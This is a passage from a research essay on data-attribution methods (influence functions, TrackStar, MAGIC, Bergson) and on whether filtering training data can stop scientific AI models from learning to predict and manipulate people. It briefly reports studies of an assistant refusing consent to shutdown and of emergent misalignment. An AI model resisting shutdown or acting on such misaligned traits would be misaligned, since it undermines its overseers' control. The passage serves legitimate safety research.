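The formula can be tested on a model with one parameter, *θ*. The training data are five 0s and five 2s, and the loss on a number *x* is ½(*x* − *θ*)². The average loss is lowest when *θ* is the mean of the data, which is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on a 2 is *θ* − 2 = −1. The influence of a 2 on *θ* is therefore −1 × −1 = 1, so giving a 2 more weight raises *θ*. Setting *ε* to −1/10 to remove one 2 gives a predicted change of −0.100. The mean of the other nine numbers is 8/9, so the true change is −0.111. The estimate is slightly too small because it uses the curvature of all ten examples when only nine remain. In a corpus of millions of documents, removing one hardly affects the curvature, so this source of error almost disappears.

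Suppose the query is a new number, 3. The loss on it is 2, and its gradient is −2. Removing one of the 2s should therefore raise the loss by −2 × −0.100 = 0.200, and the true increase is 0.228. Removing one of the 0s should lower it by 0.200, so for this query the 2s are helpful training data and the 0s are harmful.

The inverse Hessian greatly affects influence estimates in a model with many parameters. It gives more weight to training gradients in directions where changing the parameters barely raises the loss on the rest of the data. Koh and Liang illustrated this with a simple classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set appeared to help the classifier recognise a particular test image of a 7. With the full formula, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful, because they looked so different from the test image that they made the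 classifier less likely to label it a 7.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, that training reached that point, and that the change in weight is small. A language model's loss has many low points, and developers normally stop training before reaching any of them, in which case *H* may not have an inverse. Researchers usually replace *H* with a similar matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal.

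These repairs change what the formula estimates. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the score now approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit the extra document slightly better, with a penalty for changing its parameters or its predictions on other data. This may differ from the effect of training from scratch with a different corpus. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss cases where new data would cause a model to reorganise during training.

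### Approximations for billions of parameters

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang reduce the computation a little by first multiplying the query gradient by the inverse Hessian, then comparing the resulting list of numbers with the gradient of each training document. This way, they do the multiplication once per query instead of once per document. Even one such multiplication is too large to do directly, and the various methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing it in full.

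The option that takes the least compute is to drop the Hessian and measure only how similar two gradients are. A document gets a high score if it and the query would push the parameters in similar directions. TracIn adds up these scores across several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This partly accounts for when the model learned something, but ignores how the rest of the training data would counteract a change to the parameters. Grosse and colleagues found that the documents with the highest gradient similarity had no noticeable connection to the query, whereas a method that approximated the Hessian found documents that were clearly related to it.

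TRAK keeps an approximation of the Hessian and shrinks the gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix of random numbers, which reduces billions of entries to perhaps a few thousand. This projection roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are, but it adds noise that blurs small differences between documents. TRAK then estimates the curvature from the shortened gradients, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert.

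K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, simplifies the Hessian itself. It first treats the network's layers as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million parameters, so its block still has 256 trillion entries. K-FAC then assumes that the signals entering the layer are statistically independent of the gradients at its output. Two matrices of 16 million entries each can then represent the block, and they can be inverted separately. EK-FAC adds a correction by measuring how much the gradients vary along each of the directions that K-FAC identifies. Both methods ignore interactions between layers. The correction requires another pass over the data, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) skipped it in *Under the Influence* because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve the scores.

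EK-FAC made it practical to apply influence functions to large language models. Grosse and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest models previously studied this way had 300 million. They considered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. Even so, computing a gradient for every training document would have taken about as much computation as the original training, and they would have had to repeat it for each query. They found that they could compress each query's gradient drastically with hardly any error, which let them hold hundreds of queries in memory and process them all in one pass over the documents.

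Chang and colleagues compressed the training gradients instead, so that they could save them and use them for any later query. Their method, TrackStar, converts the gradient of a text *z* into a shorter list *g*(*z*) and scores a document by the cosine between its list and the query's:

$$g(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{g(z) \cdot g(q)}{\lVert g(z) \rVert \, \lVert g(q) \rVert}$$

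*V* holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, and dividing by its square root prevents a few unusually active parameters from dominating. *P* is a random projection to 65,536 numbers. *R* approximates the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the queries, so that it also gives less weight to whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. Dividing by the lengths of the lists prevents long or odd documents from ranking highly for every query. Without both *R* and this division, the ten highest-scoring passages included one stating the relevant fact for only 1.5% of the questions, compared with 51.5% for the full method.

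TrackStar's saved gradients for the 365 million passages take up 87 terabytes. The method also ranks documents without estimating how much each one changed the model's predictions, because its scores are cosines, which always lie between −1 and 1.

Another group of methods follows the training run instead of examining only the finished model. Suppose the model read document *z* at step *s* of a run of *T* steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the standard estimate of how much the loss on the query would have risen if that step had left out *z*:

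$$\eta_s \, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^{\top} \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

$\eta_t$ is the size of step *t*, $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step, and *I* is the identity matrix. Training on *z* changes the parameters slightly, and every later step weakens or redirects that change. The product in the brackets calculates the combined effect of those later steps. This approach needs neither a bowl-shaped loss nor a finished training run. But the formula describes the simplest kind of training, and most developers use the AdamW optimiser, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that predicted the effects of leaving out examples better in all four of their test settings.

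SOURCE reduces computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each. MAGIC differentiates through the entire run, step by step, so it calculates the effect of a small change in any example's weight essentially exactly. It requires a training program that can reproduce the run precisely. It also needs another backward pass through the run for each new query, which removes much of the advantage of being able to ask many questions. The result describes one run with one seed, whereas a removal effect is an average over seeds.

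### Current tools

Until recently, researchers had to program some of these methods themselves from the papers. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library from EleutherAI that includes the first public versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. Users can save compressed gradients to disk for later queries, or score a very large corpus as the program reads it and keep only the scores. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows, particularly for ambitious attempts to filter out safety-relevant knowledge. The developer of a STEM AI can follow that advice more easily than an outsider can, because SOURCE and MAGIC need information from earlier in training, and companies that publish their models often release only the final version.

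Bergson can also score individual tokens, so a researcher can see which sentence of a paper matters. Quirke and colleagues tried this on one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had been trained on little dual-use biology. They trained it further on 130 million tokens, mostly about the missing subject, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that improved its answers on a biology test. Repeating the training without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was left out. This would appeal to a developer who wants to keep a medical paper but remove its one remark about how frightened patients behave, although 130 million tokens is tiny next to a pretraining corpus.

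*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents another library, developed at the University of Illinois and Google to be fast and convenient. A layer's gradient for one document is a large table, but the program can also represent it exactly by the signals entering the layer and the gradients leaving it. For each operation, the library uses whichever form it estimates will be more efficient. On average it processed documents 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors. These runs show that the software can handle a large model, but each scored only 512 short training sequences, so none traced a model's abilities through its full training corpus.

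Most tools compute the gradients after training, even though the training program already computed and discarded them. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) saves compressed gradients and curvature statistics during training. This added 2.6% to the training time of a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% to that of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Both models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Pretraining would involve far more gradients.

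### Asking about an ability

An influence function needs a smooth measure of behaviour, so researchers use the probability of the correct answer instead of test accuracy, which is not smooth. This works, but a document can raise the probability of a query in several ways. For example, "Tom broke his sister's vase and told nobody, because he felt guilty" contains a name, a vase, a family relationship and ordinary English grammar, and a document can make the sentence more likely by improving the model's handling of any of them.

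One remedy is to subtract. Sindlinger and colleagues score each document on a correct text $q^{+}$ and on an incorrect one $q^{-}$ that differs only in the trait of interest:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, q^{+}) - \mathcal{I}(z, q^{-})$$

They used pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" to study grammar. For the vase, the incorrect version could end with "because he felt proud". An auction catalogue full of vases should raise the probability of both versions about equally, so its two scores largely cancel when subtracted. A document that shows how people behave when they feel guilty should raise the probability of the correct version more. With the basic influence formula, subtracting the scores gives exactly the influence on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so the developer can use the gradient of that difference as a single query instead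 of running two. This is not exact for methods like TrackStar that rescale each query.

A contrast still needs careful wording, because its score can partly reflect word associations. For example, "guilty" may be more common than "proud" in sentences about breaking things. The developer can reduce this effect by averaging the gradients of many varied pairs, and Bergson has an option for averaging queries. For behaviour that has no single correct answer, such as comforting someone, Quirke and colleagues suggest generating several responses to a prompt, having another language model rate each one, and using the ratings to weight the responses in the query gradient.

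Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, go further and replace the text probability altogether. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these activations. They can find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the activations, or by using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. If **v** is the direction for a concept and $a(x, \theta)$ is the model's activation on text *x*, the new measure is

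$$f(\theta) = \mathbf{v} \cdot a(x, \theta)$$

The rest of the formula stays the same, but a high score now means that a training document strengthens the model's internal representation of the concept on that text, whatever words the model then produces. The general idea is a few years old. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) used TRAK to estimate which examples mattered for a probe's predictions, and *Concept-TRAK* (2025) traced concepts in models that generate images.

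Kowal and colleagues tested their version on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained, for example, dangerous medical advice or code with security flaws. They then scored every example for its influence on an "evil" direction, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. On all four datasets, this reduced the model's rating for evil behaviour more than choosing examples with ordinary influence functions did.

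A much faster shortcut skips gradients and measures how strongly each training text activates the concept direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds instead of 1,161, and in many settings the results were about as good as those of ordinary influence functions. But the shortcut doesn't account for what the model has already learned, so a document can score highly without teaching it anything new.

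For psychology leakage, the main difficulty is finding the right direction. A probe that detects "this text is about emotions" could lead the developer to documents that mention emotions but do little to help a model predict them. Being evil is a fairly unified trait, at least in these experiments, but predicting people involves traits and feelings as different as impatience and embarrassment, and may not correspond to any one direction. Contrasting pairs are less elegant, but they test the ability more directly because a model has to make the right prediction to do well on them.

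### From document scores to a dataset score

To score a dataset, the usual method is to add up the scores of its documents:

$$\hat{\Delta}_f(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z \in S} \mathcal{I}_f(z)$$

The total score of the documents in *S* predicts how much *f* would fall if the developer removed all of them. This assumes that the effect of removing many documents is the sum of their separate effects, an assumption that Quirke and colleagues say is behind every method in their library. It fails when papers can substitute for one another. Removing any one of them then has little effect, so their scores and the total are low, even though removing them all could lower *f* much more. The scores also depend on the rest of the corpus, as removal effects do, so a developer planning to use a stripped corpus should calculate the scores for a small model trained on that corpus.

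The total and the average can rank fields differently. If 50,000 genetics papers have an average influence score of 0.2, they total 10,000. If 1,000 surgical case reports average 5, they total 5,000, although the average report is 25 times as influential as the average genetics paper. The total is the better guide to the effect of removing a whole field. The average shows which fields carry the most information about people per document, and so where deleting a few documents would have the most effect.

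The developer can estimate each field's average influence from a random sample of its documents, but a few documents can dominate that average. Grosse and colleagues found that the highest-scoring 1% of text sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For three queries, the curve that best fitted the highest scores had an infinite standard deviation, so adding a single extreme document can make a sample's average jump. Reliable totals may therefore require a very large sample.

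Many researchers look at which kinds of documents rank near the top instead of calculating each source's total influence. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared each data source's share of the highest-ranked documents with its share of the training data. For mathematical reasoning, computer code was strongly over-represented at the top, but it was also over-represented at the bottom, among the documents that made the correct reasoning less likely. A source's share of the top documents is therefore good evidence that the source matters, but poor evidence of what would happen without it. Someone who looked only at the top would conclude that code helps, when removing it could improve or worsen the model's reasoning overall.

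### What attribution has revealed about knowledge and reasoning

The early studies of language models used much weaker models than current ones, so their measurements are now mostly of historical interest, but they show the kinds of discovery that attribution makes possible. Grosse and colleagues examined a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the conversation, and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts included a science-fiction scene with a possibly lonely spaceship computer and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Their common theme was wanting to stay alive, and a filter for texts about AI would have found the spaceship scene but missed the desert story.

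Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant's replies came from imitating such texts rather than from sophisticated planning. They also found that influence was spread across a great many documents, each contributing a little. For the eight queries they examined closely, no single training sequence raised the probability of the whole response by as much as a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which is small for a response many words long.

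The results were surprising even for factual knowledge, which is easier to trace. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact in question, with at least one in its top ten for 84.5% of the questions, against 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they gave the finished model one extra training step on each of the top passages, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

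The passages that most affected the model therefore often did not state the fact. Some made the answer more likely in general, by mentioning it often or by linking certain kinds of names to certain countries. Others supplied a step in an inference. For example, a passage that said only that a Dutch writer was born in Amsterdam had a high influence on the model's answer about the writer's native language. This is probably the best argument for using attribution to find psychology leakage, because a developer who searched the corpus for statements about human behaviour could miss much of what the model learned from. However, the extra training step is a weaker test than retraining, because it adds a passage to a finished model instead of removing it from the corpus.

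Ruis and colleagues compared how models draw on training data for facts and for reasoning. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to a factual question 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The top documents for mathematical questions often demonstrated a method, such as a formula or a piece of code for calculating the slope of a line. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, whereas each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents.

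A developer could apply the same comparison to questions about people. If each question has its own set of influential documents, the model is probably relying on separate facts, such as the finding that recovered patients are more impatient, and removing a modest number of papers might be enough. If the same documents score highly on questions about guilt, impatience and embarrassment, the model has learned something more general. The developer would then want to know which datasets those documents come from and whether they share a feature that a filter could detect.

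## The case that knowledge of people has no single source in the data

A model might learn about people from so many parts of its training data, and so indirectly, that neither matched ablation nor attribution could find a dataset worth removing. Most of the arguments for this view come from online replies to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay on human models and to O'Brien's posts about filtering.

### Human interests in technical concepts

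One commenter on *Thoughts on Human Models* argued that almost any practical way of dividing up the world is implicitly human, with the possible exception of quantum field theory. A drug handbook, for instance, sorts thousands of changes in the body partly by whether patients mind them. A manual for designing footbridges limits how much a bridge may sway, partly because swaying alarms pedestrians. Neither book is about psychology, but a developer could not remove the information about people without ruining the medicine or the engineering.

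The commenter's example was research on AI systems that avoid side effects. To measure side effects, a researcher has to decide which differences between two states of the world matter. Every breath rearranges billions of air molecules, and a sensible measure ignores this because nobody cares where the molecules are. The measure therefore depends on what people value, even though it contains no explicit model of a person.

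Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by considering amounts of information. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours that an AI system might adopt, so 20 bits would pick out one behaviour from about a million. Shah argued that the most useful systems will obtain and correctly interpret the most bits, and that doing this well requires understanding people, even if only implicitly. If Shah is right, the data that make an AI useful will also tend to teach it about its users.

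Written text adds a further complication because it reflects its writer's choices. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives the example of a story about a man who has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions. To continue the story, a language model has to represent what the characters believe and want, and also what the implied author is trying to do. A physics paper has no characters, but its authors still choose which results to emphasise and which weaknesses to mention late. A model that predicts physics papers very well has probably learned something about those choices.

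Information about people can also reach a model after training. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard even to specify the task of designing a transit network without describing the people who will use it. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models can use information in a prompt well, so a model with no knowledge of people could learn some from its instructions, which studies of training data would not detect.

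Another commenter answered that the goal is to avoid particular hazards, not to remove every trace of humanity, and that a definition of "human-independent" that permits only fundamental physics is useless. This answers part of the objection well. Knowing that pedestrians dislike swaying bridges is little help in deceiving a safety inspector, and the argument about concepts gives no reason to think that every field teaches a model equally much about people. But the first commenter had another worry that is harder to dismiss. A developer who pushes hard to reduce total human modelling might end up with a system that still does some, mostly in implicit ways that are difficult to inspect.

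### What a capable model can work out for itself

*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, summarised the experiment on filtering dual-use biology. A commenter replied that a model could reconstruct the missing knowledge. For example, a model that had never read about bombs might work out from physics how to build a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. The commenter added that reconstruction uses the same reasoning that makes a model useful elsewhere, so a developer could not remove this ability without losing that usefulness.

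Delay discounting shows how this could happen with psychology. Suppose the training data cover probability and animal behaviour, but contain nothing about people choosing between sums of money. An animal that waits *d* days for food of value *R* might lose it to a rival. If the risk of loss has a constant rate *λ* per day, the food is worth $Re^{-\lambda d}$ now. The animal doesn't know *λ*, however. If its uncertainty about *λ* follows an exponential distribution with mean *K*, the average value of the food is

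$$\int_0^\infty R e^{-\lambda d} \cdot \frac{1}{K} e^{-\lambda/K} \, d\lambda = \frac{R}{1+Kd}$$

Elad and colleagues' psychiatry paper gives the same equation for human impatience, so a model good at mathematics could arrive at it without reading any psychiatry.

The derivation does not give the value of *K* for any person or show that people who have recovered from depression tend to be more impatient. Someone had to measure those things. It also does not show that people follow this curve rather than the simpler one for a known risk. A model that relied on inference would probably predict roughly how people behave in general, but would be much less accurate about particular groups. This argument does not address whether rough predictions would be enough to manipulate someone.

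Matched ablation still gives the right answer when a model can infer everything a dataset would have taught it. The removal effect is zero, and a developer who removed the dataset would gain nothing. Attribution might find the premises of the inference, as Chang and colleagues did when they traced a writer's native language to a passage about the writer's birthplace. But the premises here include probability theory, which no developer of a scientific AI would remove.

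If this argument is right, filtering should become less effective as models improve. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve", and worried that the 2025 paper had made filtering look too good. But O'Brien was thinking mainly of attackers who train a published model further or put the relevant documents in its prompt, and less of models that rediscover the missing knowledge. A commenter on O'Brien's post had become more optimistic about filtering. Settling this would require testing the same filter on models of several sizes, and O'Brien has expressed particular interest in how filtering scales.

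### Many sources, each of them enough

A model might also not need to infer anything, because the information appears in many places. Suppose surgery reports, dental records, insurance studies and patient leaflets all show that frightened people put things off. Removing any one of these sources would have no visible effect, because the model could learn the same thing from the others, as it can when two fields overlap.

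Attribution would also give each of these documents a low score. Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over a great many documents. A developer who hoped for a short list of influential documents could get a ranking of the whole corpus with nearly equal scores.

How serious this is depends on the number of sources. If there are two or three, the developer can find them by removing them together. If every field contains several, any removal large enough to show an effect may leave too little data to train a useful model.

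### Removing a grammatical construction

Some of the cleanest tests of these arguments come from grammar, because researchers can find and remove nearly every example of a construction. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained small language models on roughly as much text as a person might encounter while learning a language, then removed the sentences containing the construction and trained new models. The new models still learned the construction better than they learned altered versions of it, such as ones with the words in the wrong order.

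Sceptics can fairly cite this as a case where the knowledge remained after the obvious evidence was removed. But Misra and Mahowald then removed other evidence, and the results suggested that the models had generalised from related phrases such as "a few days". So the knowledge did have a source, and further matched ablations helped to locate it. Misra and Mahowald knew enough grammar to guess which phrases were related. A developer looking for the sources of psychological knowledge has no comparable theory, which is a good reason to use attribution to suggest candidates.

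In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to a wide range of constructions. They trained both transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and LSTMs, an older type. Both did surprisingly well on constructions missing from their training data. The transformers were better at predicting text overall but no better at this kind of generalisation. This is slight evidence against assuming that better language models are always better at filling gaps in their training data, although comparing two small networks reveals little about what happens as models grow.

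Indirect evidence does not always teach a model a grammatical rule. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted sentences containing invented words into the training data, then tested whether the models could judge the grammar of other sentences with the same words. They varied how directly the inserted sentences demonstrated the rule and how often they appeared. For some rules, the models failed even after repeated exposure to sentences that differed from the test sentences only in vocabulary.

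The difference may arise because a general pattern resembles many others in ordinary text, whereas an invented word appears only where the researchers put it. If psychology works the same way, a model trained on filtered data would learn a general tendency such as impatience more easily than a fact about a particular group of patients. The results on dual-use biology are consistent with this, because filtering there removed specialised facts that the models apparently could not reconstruct. But the biology models were small and the grammar models were smaller still, so these experiments do not show what a much more capable model would infer.

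### Eight sources of one ability

An experiment on introspection tests the argument about many sources more directly. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers added a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. They removed data from preference tuning, a stage after pretraining that uses pairs of responses to make the model more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the rejected one. The table gives the scores (correct detections minus false alarms) by category. With all eight categories, the score was 14.4.

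| Category of preference data | Score without it | Score with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| General | 13.1 | 11.9 |
| Instruction following | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Science | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| Code | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Mathematics | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| Language-processing tasks | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| Safety | 11.5 | 3.8 |

No single category was necessary. The researchers write in the main text that every category is sufficient, but in a table caption that none is. Each category alone produced a positive score, but the score for safety data, 3.8 with a margin of 2.7, is barely distinguishable from zero.

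The ability therefore had many sources of very unequal importance. Multilingual data mattered most in both columns, but below first place the two columns give almost entirely different rankings. General data had the second-highest score alone, yet removing it made the second-smallest difference. Across all eight categories, the rank correlation between the drop from removing a category and its score alone is about −0.02. Noise probably explains part of this, because the drops other than the multilingual one are no larger than random variation could easily produce. Still, a developer who ranked these categories using only one of the two designs should not trust much of the list beyond the top.

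Another part of the experiment supports the sceptics better than the table does. When the researchers kept the same response pairs but randomly swapped which response counted as preferred, the score fell to 0.6. When they trained the model to imitate the preferred responses without the rejected ones, the score fell to −13.5, which means more false alarms than correct detections. Changing how the model learned from the data had a much larger effect than removing any subject. If the ability to predict people also depends on the form of training, a search through subjects could miss the main cause.

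However, the analogy with psychology leakage is loose, because noticing a change in one's own activity is very different from predicting another person. The researchers also tuned a pretrained model on only 5,000 response pairs, so the tuning probably built on what the model had already learned. Many datasets might bring out such an ability even if few could teach it from scratch.

### When a ranking is still useful

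The main reply to the sceptics is that a developer does not need to find a single source. If two fields are equally valuable for scientific work but one teaches a model three times as much about people, the developer should drop that field first, even if twenty others also contribute a little. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of inequality in an experiment on coding and mathematics, where one broad collection of educational web pages mattered more than any of the specialised datasets.

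The reply works only if removing the highest-ranked fields reduces the ability. If the fields' contributions roughly add up, each removal reduces it. If any one of twenty fields is enough to teach the whole ability, the model keeps all of it until all twenty are removed, and the order of removal doesn't matter. The introspection results fall between these extremes. Removing one category usually made little difference, but a developer who could keep only one would have had good reason to choose safety data over multilingual data.

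A ranking also has to reflect real differences between fields. Telling small effects apart takes many training runs, and if all twenty fields have nearly the same small effect, the developer could spend a lot of money only to learn that the choice of field hardly matters.

### What the sceptics recommend

Developers could instead use judgement to decide which fields an AI needs and leave out the rest, without measuring what each field teaches. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that developers should decide whether to model humans at the start of a project, because if human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. They suggest that an AI trained in virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British politician Sarah Edwards similarly questioned why developers need to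 train models on everything if the public sector will use them for specific tasks.

Choosing which fields to exclude by judgement takes little work and avoids arguments about statistics, but it is still open to the sceptics' own objections. Leaving out psychiatry and neuroscience will achieve very little if knowledge of people really is spread throughout the data. If leaving them out does achieve something, the knowledge is unevenly distributed, and measurement could improve on the developer's guesses. Exclusion by judgement makes the most sense for a developer who expects large differences between fields but lacks the resources to measure them, or who is willing to give up whole areas of medicine to be safe.

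The developer could also ignore the question of sources and just test the finished model. If the model can't predict people, the developer has succeeded. But if it can, the developer has already paid for the training and can't tell from the test what to change. Matched ablation requires such a test anyway, so testing complements the search for sources more than it replaces it.

Shah would go further and accept that useful AI systems will model people. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a long conversation between the two on this question. Shah's summary gives the main counterargument to avoiding human models, which is that people could no longer oversee the system's thinking. A system under close oversight is likely to learn about its overseers, and the oversight might make it much safer. O'Brien recommends that developers who publish their models invest heavily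 in safeguards that survive further training, because filtering alone will not stop a determined attacker.

### Evidence that would count against them

The sceptics' arguments imply different experimental results, so a developer could test each one separately. If the concepts of technical fields carry a lot of information about people, a model trained only on physics, chemistry and engineering should do well on a test of predicting people. A score close to chance would suggest that those concepts carry little of the relevant information, provided the model could understand the questions.

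If knowledge of people has no single source, adding any one life-science field to that corpus should raise the score by about the same amount. If psychiatry raised it by 8 points and an equal quantity of molecular biology raised it by 1, with enough runs to rule out chance, psychiatry would be the main source among the fields tested. The developer should then test adding molecular biology to a corpus that already contains psychiatry, and psychiatry to one that already contains molecular biology, because each field's gain could depend on which was added first.

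Testing the argument from inference requires models of several sizes. At each size, the developer would train one set of models with the life sciences and one without, then compare their scores. If larger models can work out what they have not read, the gap between the two sets should shrink as the models grow. A gap that stayed the same or widened would count against the argument, at least over the range tested. A shrinking gap would be a serious warning, but only if the models without the life sciences were catching up, since the gap would also shrink if both sets were approaching a perfect score on a test that had become too easy.

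## Which tests show that a model can predict people

Matched ablation and attribution both measure a dataset's effect on one target measure, and two reasonable target measures can give opposite answers. For example, post-training turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, and whether its data seems to teach the model about people depends on the test. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that post-trained models nearly always predicted people's responses in psychology experiments less well than their pretrained versions did. But *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) found that post-training improved models' overall accuracy on stories about what a character believes.

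The various abilities may still be related. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports suggestive evidence that language models use some of the same internal mechanisms to reason about mental states and to work out what a speaker means. But no single test covers all of "predicting people", so a developer should choose tests that resemble the danger it wants to avoid.

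### Everyday situations and false beliefs

SocialIQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. An example in its format is "Kai forgot a friend's birthday. How would the friend feel afterwards?", with the answers "hurt", "proud" and "sleepy". Guessing gives 33%, and even models with 1.6 billion parameters can score over 50%, which makes the benchmark convenient. Researchers have used it to trace social reasoning in an open 7-billion-parameter model. But the right answer is whatever most people would feel, and a model can sometimes find it from word associations alone. A high score shows general social knowledge and is only weak evidence that a model could manipulate anyone.

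False-belief tests are closer to manipulation, because deceiving people involves keeping track of what they wrongly believe. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 models 192 versions of 12 short stories. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. The model then completes "Ed goes to get the keys from the" or, in some versions, "Ed thinks the keys are in the". The right answer is the hall if Ed did not see the move and the study if he did. People get 83% of the false-belief versions right.

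A model's accuracy on the false-belief versions can be misleading by itself. The table gives results for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, at the end of pretraining. The last column adds the two accuracies and subtracts 100, which gives how much more often the model names the old location when Ed missed the move than when he saw it, so a model that ignores what Ed saw gets zero.

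| Parameters | Sentence ending | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Sensitivity to what Ed saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | "goes to get" | 25 | 77 | 2 |
| 1 billion | "thinks" | 29 | 75 | 4 |
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56 | 69 | 25 |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 54 | 90 | 44 |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94 | 19 | 13 |
| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 83 | 75 | 58 |
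| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98 | 35 | 33 |

With the "thinks" ending, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 94% of the false-belief versions correctly, but mostly because it named the old location regardless of what Ed had seen. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when someone is mistaken, and that models learn to associate the verb with false beliefs. An ablation that used only false-belief accuracy could therefore identify a dataset that teaches only this association. Sensitivity is a better target measure because the association raises accuracy on the false-belief versions and lowers it on the true-belief versions.

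De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that newer models trained to reason step by step before answering cope better with reworded stories. They think the improvement comes from finding the right solution more reliably rather than from a new way of reasoning about minds. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at false-belief stories with the "goes to get" ending, but they measured the probability of the next word without letting the models reason first.

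### What a particular person will choose

The most direct test is to predict what real people did. Psych-101 contains transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. In one experiment, participants had to work out a rule for sorting shapes. A transcript records that the participant saw a small white triangle, pressed R, and learned that R was correct. After several more shapes, the model has to predict which key the participant pressed for a big black triangle.

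*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on these transcripts. On participants not in its training data, the resulting model, also called Centaur, had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original model and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original model and 57% for the psychological models. Centaur also predicted people better than the original model did on new tasks from Psych-201, a larger 2026 collection of 26 million responses from 208,000 people.

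Critics have asked whether Centaur uses the content of the experiments or only patterns in participants' key presses. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in the four tasks where Centaur did best with an instruction to always choose J. Centaur still predicted participants better than the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except participants' past choices, it was still better on two.

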